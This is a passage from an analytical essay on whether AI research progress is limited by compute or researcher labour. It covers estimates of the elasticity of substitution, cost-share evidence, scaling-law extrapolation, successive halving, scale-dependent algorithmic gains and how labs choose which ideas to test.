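Whitfill and Wu reran both regressions on parts of the data and with other methods. The standard errors in brackets come from their simulations, except in the last row, for which they report only ordinary standard errors.

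| Sample or method | Company-years | Sigma, raw compute | Sigma, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

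They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but not the middle one. With a different calculation of the compute price, sigma drops to 0.89, which makes labour and compute mild complements, though the data can't rule out a value above 1. With equal weights, a sigma of 0.89 would cap research effort at a little over 300 times today's level, whereas above 1 there is no cap. The estimate for the period since 2020, which is most like the present, is also within one standard error of 1.

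The last row tries to deal with a different problem, which is that researchers may have become more productive for some unrelated reason. That would raise their pay and might also lead them to use more compute each, so the two could rise together even if labs weren't substituting compute for labour. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price change that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, assuming that local wages affect a lab's research only through its wage bill. The results barely changed. But local wages, compute use and the size of frontier runs may all have risen together for other reasons, so the method doesn't fully separate the effect of price changes from that of other changes over the decade.

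The other inputs also involve much guesswork. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and include sales and operations staff. If those departments grew faster than research after 2022, research labour grew more slowly than total headcount, and the raw-compute estimate of sigma is too low. Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. They also guessed which chips each company used each year.

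The compute figures are hard to reconcile with reported spending. This method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at no more than about 1.3 × 10^25 calculations. Renting that much would cost between $16 million and $73 million at the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, but OpenAI's reported bill for research compute was $1 billion. The gap would not distort comparisons with 2016 if it was equally large then, but nobody knows whether it was.

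Measures of raw compute also leave out better algorithms. If these let the same chips run more useful experiments, the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price, and the effective amount grew faster than the raw count. Correcting for both moves an estimate of sigma that is above 1 closer to 1, but never below it. In the made-up example, an eightfold gain in A would lower sigma from 2 to 1.4.

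Adding data from more recent years won't necessarily improve the estimates. Whitfill and Wu count only human employees as labour, which was reasonable up to 2023 and doubtful for 2024. By September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude was writing 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. A regression that included 2026 would have to count part of the company's compute as labour, and Anthropic doesn't publish what share that is. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the near-frontier estimate mostly reflects an assumption about missing data and the raw-compute estimate may measure the wrong thing.

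### What the split of spending implies

A company's budget also contains information about elasticities at a single point in time. If a company has chosen the cheapest mix, the last dollar it spends on labour adds as much research effort as the last dollar it spends on compute. Otherwise it could get more research effort from the same budget by moving money from one to the other. Suppose that 1% more compute would cost $10 million and 1% more labour $7 million. Since each dollar adds the same effort, the extra compute adds 10/7 as much effort as the extra labour. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two elasticities sum to 1, and each equals that input's share of spending.

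Cunningham and colleagues derive this cost-share rule for any number of inputs. The assumption about doubling is harmless because the parallelisation penalty applies later, when effort turns into progress.

The example uses OpenAI's numbers, scaled down. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so labour's elasticity is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same rule to get their compute exponent of two thirds, which gave the lower labour exponent in the previous section. They averaged compute's 59% share of spending with the share of about 75% they got after leaving out non-research staff, adding stock-based pay and counting more kinds of R&D.

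Estimates of spending on research compute and labour depend heavily on which costs are counted. Epoch AI's adjustment for amortisation doubles research compute spending to $2 billion, and adding the training budget and subtracting the cost of the final training runs gives $4.5 billion. If salary is only 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, $700 million in salaries means $1.75 billion in total pay.

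| Experimental compute, 2024 | Labour's share, salaries only | Labour's share, total pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| $2 billion, after Epoch AI's adjustment | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| $4.5 billion, all R&D compute except final runs | 0.13 | 0.28 |

In a Cobb-Douglas function, the values in this table imply that ten times the labour would produce between 1.4 and 4.3 times the research effort. The bottom right-hand cell, 0.28, probably matches the definitions of L and E most closely. However, its compute figure includes synthetic data and unreleased models, which makes labour's share too low, and its pay figure includes people who do no research, which makes it too high.

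Audited accounts from two smaller companies show similar shares. Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute and $48 million of staff costs for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and $183 million and $72 million for Z.ai in the first half. Labour's share is 0.25 at MiniMax and 0.28 at Z.ai, or about 0.3 at both after subtracting final training runs from compute at Denain and Wu's rates. The staff costs include stock-based pay. They also cover all employees, so the share for researchers alone must be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

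The rule only works if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the market price. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in its filing that it has consistently lacked the compute to meet customer demand. If it can't buy more chips at the market price, an extra chip is worth more to the company than its price, and compute's elasticity is higher than its share of spending. The same applies to labour if a company can't find enough good researchers, or has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more.

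Some people close to the debate think the labour distortion is very large. One reader of an early draft of Whitfill and Wu's paper guessed that Anthropic would speed up 1.5-fold with twice the researchers but only 1.18-fold with twice the compute. Those guesses imply that labour's elasticity is about 2.5 times compute's, so the company should have been spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The same reader thought the actual ratio was only about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. Either the guesses are wrong or the companies are far from the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If the companies are far from it, the regressions are unreliable too, because they assume that companies choose the cheapest mix.

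Even an accurate cost share measures only the return to a little more labour at today's mix of labour and compute. Estimating sigma, which governs how quickly that return falls as labour grows, requires seeing how the shares change as prices change. Anthropic's filing supplies part of that record. It lists the cost of serving customers separately, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. Calculating labour's share would also require researchers' pay for both periods. Across all workloads, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold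 at OpenAI. Staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so the wage bill could have kept pace with compute spending if pay per person rose quickly enough.

### The evidence from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu, the debate relied mainly on work by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, the source of Epoch AI's sigma of 0.7. They studied how individual American factories combine machinery and workers, then used the results to produce an estimate for manufacturing as a whole. That estimate reflects both changes in each plant's own mix of machines and workers and customers switching to products from plants that use more of whichever input has become cheaper.

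The second process has no obvious counterpart inside an AI lab. A lab can move effort between lines of research, but if a result needs a large experiment, the lab can't always substitute one that needs only thinking. That would make sigma lower in AI than in manufacturing. The first process probably makes sigma higher in AI, since, as Davidson argued, experiments are easier to shrink than factories. It is hard to say whether 0.7 is too high or too low without knowing which difference is bigger.

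Manufacturing also has no equivalent to the growth of frontier models. A machine that could press a car door ten years ago can still press one, but researchers may no longer learn much about current models from an experiment from ten years ago. Estimates from factory data therefore don't depend on the choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments, which moves the AI estimate from one extreme to the other.

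### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the history of AI rules out low values of sigma. By his estimate, the compute used for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The number of people working at the frontier grew by only three or four orders of magnitude. If compute and labour were strong complements, the number of researchers should have become a hard limit long ago, and extra compute should now add almost nothing to progress.

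The formula supports his argument. If labour and compute had equal elasticities in 2012, rho is −0.4, and compute has since grown 10,000 times as much as labour, compute's elasticity would now be about 0.025. By the cost-share rule, companies would then be spending around 2.5% of their research budgets on compute. The figures above imply that OpenAI spent between a third and nine tenths of its research budget on compute.

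The evidence against a low sigma is that compute kept a large share of the budget even though it became vastly cheaper relative to pay. The growth in quantities isn't enough evidence on its own, because at any sigma above zero companies would have responded to this price change by buying more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute regression measures the same thing more carefully, and its results mostly match Greenblatt's.

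Davidson accepted the objection to the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a rho above −0.2. But he thinks the objection is much weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has changed little over the decade, because frontier runs got bigger as compute grew. He estimates that effective labour grew only about tenfold, after allowing for duplication and declining average quality. With rho at −0.4, labour's elasticity would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. Experiments would be a tighter constraint than before, but extra researchers would still be useful, which is roughly what the labs' behaviour suggests. This version also explains why companies keep spending so much on compute, since they need more of it just to keep the number of near-frontier experiments from falling.

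Greenblatt's other argument is a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's compute, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, he argues, a company whose staff think ten times faster and are all as good as the best should progress perhaps ten times faster. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to labour ran out exactly at the level of today's researchers.

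Davidson considers this the best argument against the near-frontier version. Someone who believes in strong complements has to say that the slow company would have no use for more compute. He finds that hard to believe, since the company could at least run everything at large scale or let a program search through designs.

The argument from coincidence is weaker than it looks, however. Companies hire people and buy chips until neither is in great surplus, so one would expect the curve to bend near today's mix. The CES formula with equal weights and rho at −0.4 has this shape: cutting labour to a tenth slows research by a factor of 4, while ten times the labour speeds it up by a factor of only 2.4. One can therefore accept that the slow company would be much slower without expecting an equally large gain for the fast one. Accepting a tenfold slowdown does make a very low ceiling on the gain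 less plausible, because it is hard to reconcile with a formula that predicts a fourfold slowdown.

### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of existing data will add little, and propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets to see how much each group improves the software. Random allocation would solve the main problem with company records, in which labour, compute, prices and the size of frontier runs all changed together. It would also let the experimenters measure E instead of inferring it. They suggest a companion study of how well gains from small training runs carry over to large ones, which bears directly on the choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments. They acknowledge that checking a result at frontier scale takes more compute than most organisations have.

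Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, giving some teams more people and others more compute. They consider this the ideal test but expensive, and suggest using AI systems instead of extra people to save money. That would measure something slightly different, since AI labour may be better at some parts of research than others. The experimenters would also have to keep the chips running the AI researchers separate from those running the experiments.

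The cheapest proposal is to survey managers at AI labs. They would estimate how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice of both. If the speedup from doubling both equals the product of the two separate speedups, the elasticity of substitution (sigma) is 1. If it is greater, the inputs are complements, and if it is smaller, they are substitutes. This test works for any parallelisation penalty that applies to all research effort.

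Managers' estimates of the gain from doubling research labour are not very informative, because values of rho that imply very different ceilings on the gain from adding labour predict almost the same gain from doubling it, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell them apart. Questions about a hundredfold increase would distinguish these values much better, but managers have no experience of anything like it.

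An experiment could get around this by cutting a team's compute. If doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, a team with its usual staff and a hundredth of its usual compute is a small-scale model of a lab with a hundred times the labour. The team should keep about 3% of its normal research effort if rho is −0.5, and nearly 8% if rho is −0.1. Cutting its compute for a few months is much cheaper than hiring a hundred times as many people. But a short trial would probably make compute look more essential than it is, because the team would need time to learn to work with so little and its results would still have to hold up in large models.

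Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure sigma. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier labs as future work.

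## How far can better experiments replace more compute?

Even without a reliable value for sigma, we can consider what additional researchers would do in a lab that can't buy more chips. They would spend much of their time finding ways to learn more from each GPU-hour, which has the same effect in the formulas above as a larger E. Labs already use all the methods below to some degree, so the gain from extra labour is limited to using them better than labs do now.

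### Small tests and scaling laws

As researchers train larger language models on more text, the models' prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use this one:

loss = floor + k × T^(−alpha)

T is training compute, k is a constant, and the floor is the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. For modern Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, the measured alpha is 0.093. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the loss above the floor.

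To compare an old method with a new one, researchers train both at several small sizes, fit a curve to each method's losses, and use the curves to predict the losses at full size. Suppose they use four sizes, each taking three times the compute of the one before, and the largest takes a thousandth of the compute of a full run. All eight small runs together use about 0.3% of the compute of one full run, whereas a direct comparison takes two full runs. The labour goes into choosing the sizes, tuning every small model properly and judging whether the curves will predict accurately at full size. Better extrapolation raises x in the formula for near-frontier experiments.

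Extrapolating from small experiments fails when the fitted curve is slightly wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to decide how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more training text, and their rule put most of it into the model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that model size and training text should grow about equally. Other researchers later traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's test models, some parameters left out of the count, and a badly chosen training setting. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's rule wastes almost no compute at 10^19 calculations, so a direct comparison at that scale would not have revealed the problem. The rule takes 3.7 times the necessary compute at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, and about 18 times at 10^24 calculations.

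### Stopping weak runs early

Suppose a lab has 16 candidate changes, and a full test of each takes 16 days on one machine. Testing all of them fully would take 256 machine-days. With successive halving, the lab instead runs all 16 for a day and drops the weaker eight. It continues the rest, dropping the weaker half each time the run length doubles.

| Day reached | Candidates running | Machine-days added | Candidates dropped |
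|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 8 | – |

The total is 48 machine-days, less than a fifth of what running everything would take. If the lab has to restart a run each time instead of resuming it from a saved copy, the total is 80. The winner takes 16 days with saved copies and 31 with restarts, so halving frees machines for other work but doesn't shorten the wait.

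Halving discards candidates that start slowly but finish well. If the best of the 16 has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four cuts, it reaches the end only 66% of the time. Small improvements are also hard to detect early. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that AI companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute. With an alpha of 0.093, such an improvement removes less than 2% of the loss above the floor, and random variation between runs could hide that.

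A program can apply the halving rule without help. Researchers add value by finding early signs that predict the final result. For example, Gundlach and colleagues needed a good learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, for each of 11 model sizes. They tried eight rates per size, giving each trial 5% of the usual training text, then fitted a curve to the eight results and chose the rate at its lowest point. Together, the eight trials used 40% as much compute as one normal run and a twentieth as much as eight complete runs.

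### Several changes in one run

A lab that tests eight changes one at a time needs nine runs, including a baseline with none of them. It can cut this to two runs by putting all eight changes into a single model, but if that model does badly, the lab doesn't know which change was responsible. Even if the model does well, several of the changes may be useless or harmful.

Careful design can get more information from the same number of runs. Eight runs cover every combination of three changes, and researchers can estimate each change's effect by comparing the four runs that include it with the four that don't. Testing one change at a time takes 16 runs to reach the same precision and, unlike the eight-run design, can't show whether the changes help or hinder one another. But the number of combinations doubles with each added change, so ten changes have 1,024. To run only a fraction of those,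 researchers must assume that most interactions are negligible.

Multiplying separately measured gains can badly overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from a set of historical improvements and got 21.7-fold, while a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. But in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined three changes in a small model and measured a 3.5-fold gain, close to the 3.6-fold product of the separate gains.

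### Faster code and fewer wasted runs

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. FlashAttention reduces this waiting during attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to the others, by dividing the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for a model with about 50 million parameters and from 484 to 320 minutes for one with about 110 million. The same chips could therefore complete 1.3 to 1.5 times as many runs in the same time.

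Gains of this sort run out. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. The training chips that sat idle for 75% of one stage of Olmo 3 could have done at most four times as much work, and adding programmers can't increase that gain once the idle time is gone.

Preventing failed runs can free even less compute. Researchers can try new code on a tiny model before they launch a large job, and they can check each other's settings. In the Moshi project, avoiding every such mistake would have freed only about a seventh of the compute. Some faults also don't show up in small trials. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up Transformers trained with SGD, a simple training method, with more than 128 examples per step.

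A run that finishes normally but gives the wrong answer may be a worse waste. For years researchers believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam, a more elaborate method, for training Transformers, until a later study found very little difference with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Its loss was 6.5 with the settings earlier researchers recommended, but changing one setting reduced it to 5.9. A lab that skipped this check would have overestimated the advantage of newer methods. Such checks also use compute, which is one reason researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

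### Analysis without new runs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3.7-fold estimate of the waste from Kaplan's rule without training any models according to that rule. They used Hoffmann's published formula, which gives the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, to find the loss for the combinations Kaplan recommended. Then they calculated how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss under the better rule. Measuring the waste by experiment would have required deliberately training large models inefficiently.

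The answer took almost no new compute because Hoffmann's team had already done the training runs behind the formula, but any errors in the formula carry over to the answer. It also can't show which rule developers followed at the time. Mathematical proof is safer where it applies. If a faster program is proven to perform exactly the same calculation, researchers don't need a full training run to check the resulting model's quality. But most proposed improvements change the calculation, and researchers can seldom predict from theory how much they will help.

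### Improvements that grow with scale

All the methods that rely on small or short runs assume that those runs are a fair guide to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They began by removing modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most features, the increase was less than twofold. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, together gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned above. Even with published estimates added for features they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

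They then trained three kinds of model at sizes between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters: a modern Transformer, a Transformer with four features changed back to older versions, and an LSTM. The two Transformers had almost the same alpha, 0.093 and 0.089, so the newer features gave about the same benefit at every size. The LSTM's alpha was 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. That advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, and the fitted curves imply about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute.

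Extending the curves to 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain for the switch from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from two old ideas that produced larger gains as training runs got bigger.

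The estimate for 2023 is uncertain because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from final experiments that took three days on eight GPUs. If the difference between the LSTM's slope and the Transformer's were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold; if it were 25% larger, the total would be almost 36,000-fold. Epoch AI objects that the dependence on scale could change with scale. The project also included no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the historical gain.

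Small runs greatly understated the Transformer's gain but pointed in the right direction, so these results don't show that small tests would have missed it. The Transformer was already well ahead at the easiest target, and the difference in slopes was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. However, the researchers already knew which architecture had won and had good settings for it.

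### Improvements that look bad in small models

Josephson makes the stronger claim that the most important advances may not help small models, or may even make them worse. He calls these advances compute-dependent, and those that help at any scale compute-independent. His evidence is a survey of past improvements and experiments by his own team, Sanderson and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps and measured how much compute each change saved, as a ratio. A value below 1 means that the changed model needed more compute than the original.

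| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

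A lab that tested only the smaller model would have rejected the last two changes, although developers later used both in much larger models. Josephson compares the 3.5-fold gain from compute-independent advances with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from compute-dependent advances, mainly the Transformer. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to the compute-dependent advances.

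The experiments are too small to support the division between compute-dependent and compute-independent gains. The 3.5-fold gain comes from the smaller model and fell to 1.8-fold in the larger one, so the supposedly compute-independent gains also depended on scale. Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral, with no measured gain from either. Multi-query attention is also a poor example because it is mainly meant to make a finished model cheaper to run. For sparse attention in the larger model, the team reports a lower loss than the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with a gain factor below 1. The large figure for the Transformer comes from published translation results, not from these experiments.

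Small tests can also mislead in the opposite direction. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. A lab can discover this kind of error by running one larger test, but it may never retry a good idea that did badly in a small test. Successive halving discards such ideas automatically.

When Josephson wrote his essay, he already knew of Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of the most powerful chips, which is probably enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances without constant frontier-sized runs. This is a reason to doubt that outsiders with little compute can keep up. It also suggests that a large company could keep finding such advances after its compute stops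 growing, because it could still run experiments of that size.

### How much compute past innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

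The Transformer was one of the improvements that took little compute to discover, even though it gains the most from scale in the LSTM comparison. All the training runs in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 calculations, on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 working at its maximum speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the larger of the original Transformers matched a rival translation system that had taken about 50 times as much compute. Most of the Transformer's value, however, appeared only when others trained bigger models.

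Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed attempts and later checks at larger scale, which may have used far more compute than the original experiments. He also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of compute or 95%. If the few that matter most also take the most compute to confirm, a limit that blocked half the innovations on his list could block most of the progress.

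The compute per innovation is rising too. Excluding the nine innovations that took almost none, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 calculations. But researchers who have more compute tend to use it, so the trend doesn't show how much they needed. Barnett expects that with less compute, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

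### A model in which algorithms need scale

Even if experiments were free, a lab with fixed training compute might be unable to use what it discovered. Forecasters usually assume that capability is proportional to A × T, so doubling algorithmic efficiency is always as good as doubling training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

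Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, just as in the usual model. Raising A further, to 200, adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithm. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. With T fixed, capability can never exceed T², however many researchers the lab employs.

The same formula shows why small tests can miss an improvement. If the lab runs its tests at a T of 10, an algorithm with an A of 50 and one with an A of 100 both give a capability of 100. The better one gives a higher capability only in runs where T is above 50.

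The measurements in language models are much less extreme. The Transformer beat the LSTM at every scale tested, and the newer Transformer features helped about equally at all scales. However, the model also has a separate limit that comes from T, and experiments that are better or need less compute only make E go further.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past algorithms favoured large scale. Researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would benefit from it. A lab that will never have enough compute to use a method has little reason to look for it and can't check that it works. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might look instead for methods that make better use of the compute they have, as academic labs already do to some extent.

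Epoch AI asks why, if many changes that halve the necessary compute at every scale were easy to find, nobody has found them. Such changes are as valuable to a growing lab as to one that has stopped growing, so companies already had strong reason to look for them. The same argument doesn't work for methods that do unusually well at today's scale but lose their advantage beyond it, because growing labs had less reason to look for those. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the largest training runs have kept growing.

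Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worth having. A lab whose compute stopped growing today could still have many improvements from the current set left to find, but that set could also be smaller than earlier ones.

### What is cheap to test

Research that makes the same calculation run faster takes the least compute to check, because researchers can confirm that the outputs match and time a few training steps. Some of these checks need many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory across machines, took almost no training, but its inventors used hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s, by Barnett's figures.

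Changes to single components, such as normalisation or word-order encoding, also take fairly little compute to test, because a few small models give a reasonable estimate of the gain. The shrinking gains in the table above are a good reason to test more than one model size.

New architectures take more compute to test, since researchers have to train several sizes and tune each one separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design gives a twofold efficiency gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but the estimate is sevenfold at 10^22 calculations in one and 20-fold at only 10^20 in the other. Even specialists who measure how a gain changes with scale can disagree widely.

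Improvements to training data are easy to test on small models, but extrapolating the results to larger ones is risky. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in data and in model design between 2019 and 2025, and found much larger gains from data. They call it naive to conclude that the work on model design mattered much less. Their models were small, and improvements like the Transformer help small models least. Some data methods may also stop working at scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute.

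Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind recent reasoning models, takes a lot of compute to test. A model learns from its successful attempts, so one that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, although nobody has measured how the gain depends on compute. A lab can skip pretraining by starting from a large model it already has, but that model still has to generate many attempts in each experiment. With fixed compute, a lab can run few experiments of this size, so its choice of which ideas to test matters a lot.

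## When does choosing which ideas to test become the bottleneck?

Suppose a lab's researchers propose 50 ideas a month and the lab has enough compute to test ten. After a year, 480 ideas are waiting. If the lab tests them in the order they arrived, the newest will wait four years. If the lab hires enough people to propose 100 ideas a month, it still tests ten, and the queue grows more than twice as fast.

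If a lab proposes eight ideas a month and has enough compute to test more, it can test a ninth as well. Once it proposes more ideas than it can test, another idea helps only if the lab tests it instead of a worse one. The lab therefore has to recognise that the idea is better before testing it.

### Ten tests, a hundred ideas

Suppose the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a lab can test ten of them. Its researchers first forecast the value of every idea, and r is the correlation between their forecasts and the true values. An r of 0 means the forecasts are worthless, and an r of 1 means they are perfect. The lab tests the ten ideas with the highest forecasts. On average, these are better than the mean idea by

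r × i standard deviations

where i is how far the ten highest forecasts lie, on average, above the mean forecast, measured in standard deviations of the forecasts. Multiplying by r corrects for luck, since an idea with a very high forecast is usually partly good and partly overrated. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the best animals.

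The value of i is about 1.75 when the lab picks ten ideas from 100 and 2.67 when it picks ten from 1,000. The table gives the average value of a tested idea, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Ideas to choose from | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 2.67 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.02 | 3.37 |

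Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the gain by about half, or not at all if r is 0. Tripling r triples the gain. A lab with an r of 0.2 would need about 50 million ideas to choose its ten as well as a lab with an r of 0.6 chooses from 100.

Suppose that in this example the average idea is worth nothing, so all the value comes from choosing well. With ten ideas for every test, 1% more ideas raises the total value of the tested ideas by 0.27%, 1% more tests raises it by 0.73%, and a 1% higher r raises it by 1%. Adding ideas helps less when there are already more ideas per test. With 100 ideas for every test, 1% more ideas raises the total value by 0.13%, and 1% more tests raises it by 0.87%.

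These figures overstate the importance of forecasts in one respect, because a lab can discard an idea that fails its test. If the lab picks ten ideas from 100 to test and keeps only the best, that idea is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when r is 0, 1.9 when r is 0.2 and 2.3 when r is 0.6. Tripling r from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore increases the distance above the mean by only about a quarter, because much of the selection is based on test results.

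Forecasts matter more if most ideas are bad and the lab can use every good one. Suppose only one idea in six is an improvement, and the lab adopts each improvement it finds. The average gain per test is then 0.08 standard deviations when r is 0, 0.15 when r is 0.2 and 0.36 when r is 0.6. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore makes each test 2.4 times as productive with the same compute.

### How labour can improve the choice

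Extra researchers can improve the forecasts instead of adding ideas to the queue. If 14 people make forecasts that each have an r of 0.2, and their errors are independent, the average forecast has an r of about 0.6. But researchers who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts can't raise r above 0.28.

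A small experiment is also a forecast of how an idea will perform at larger scale. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes labs that test ideas at increasing scale and drop the weaker ones at each stage. At later stages, r is higher because the researchers have seen more results. Judgement matters most before the first test, when there are no results for the idea yet, and when the next test needs much more compute than the last.

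Faster coding can also improve the choice of which ideas to test. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, a lab divides its chips among several teams so that one team's experiments can run while another team writes code, even though some projects are less promising than others. If coding took almost no time, the lab could keep its chips busy with the best project alone.

### What else can limit progress

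A lab's main limit shows up in what is waiting for what.

| Main limit | What the lab looks like | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Chips stand idle while good ideas wait for code | More or faster coders |
| Idea supply | The lab has tested nearly everything it can think of, or new proposals repeat old ones | Different ideas |
| Selection | Many ideas are waiting, their values differ widely, and forecasts are poor | Better forecasts |
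| Compute | Many good ideas are waiting, and the lab already ranks them about as well as anyone could | More tests, or cheaper ones |

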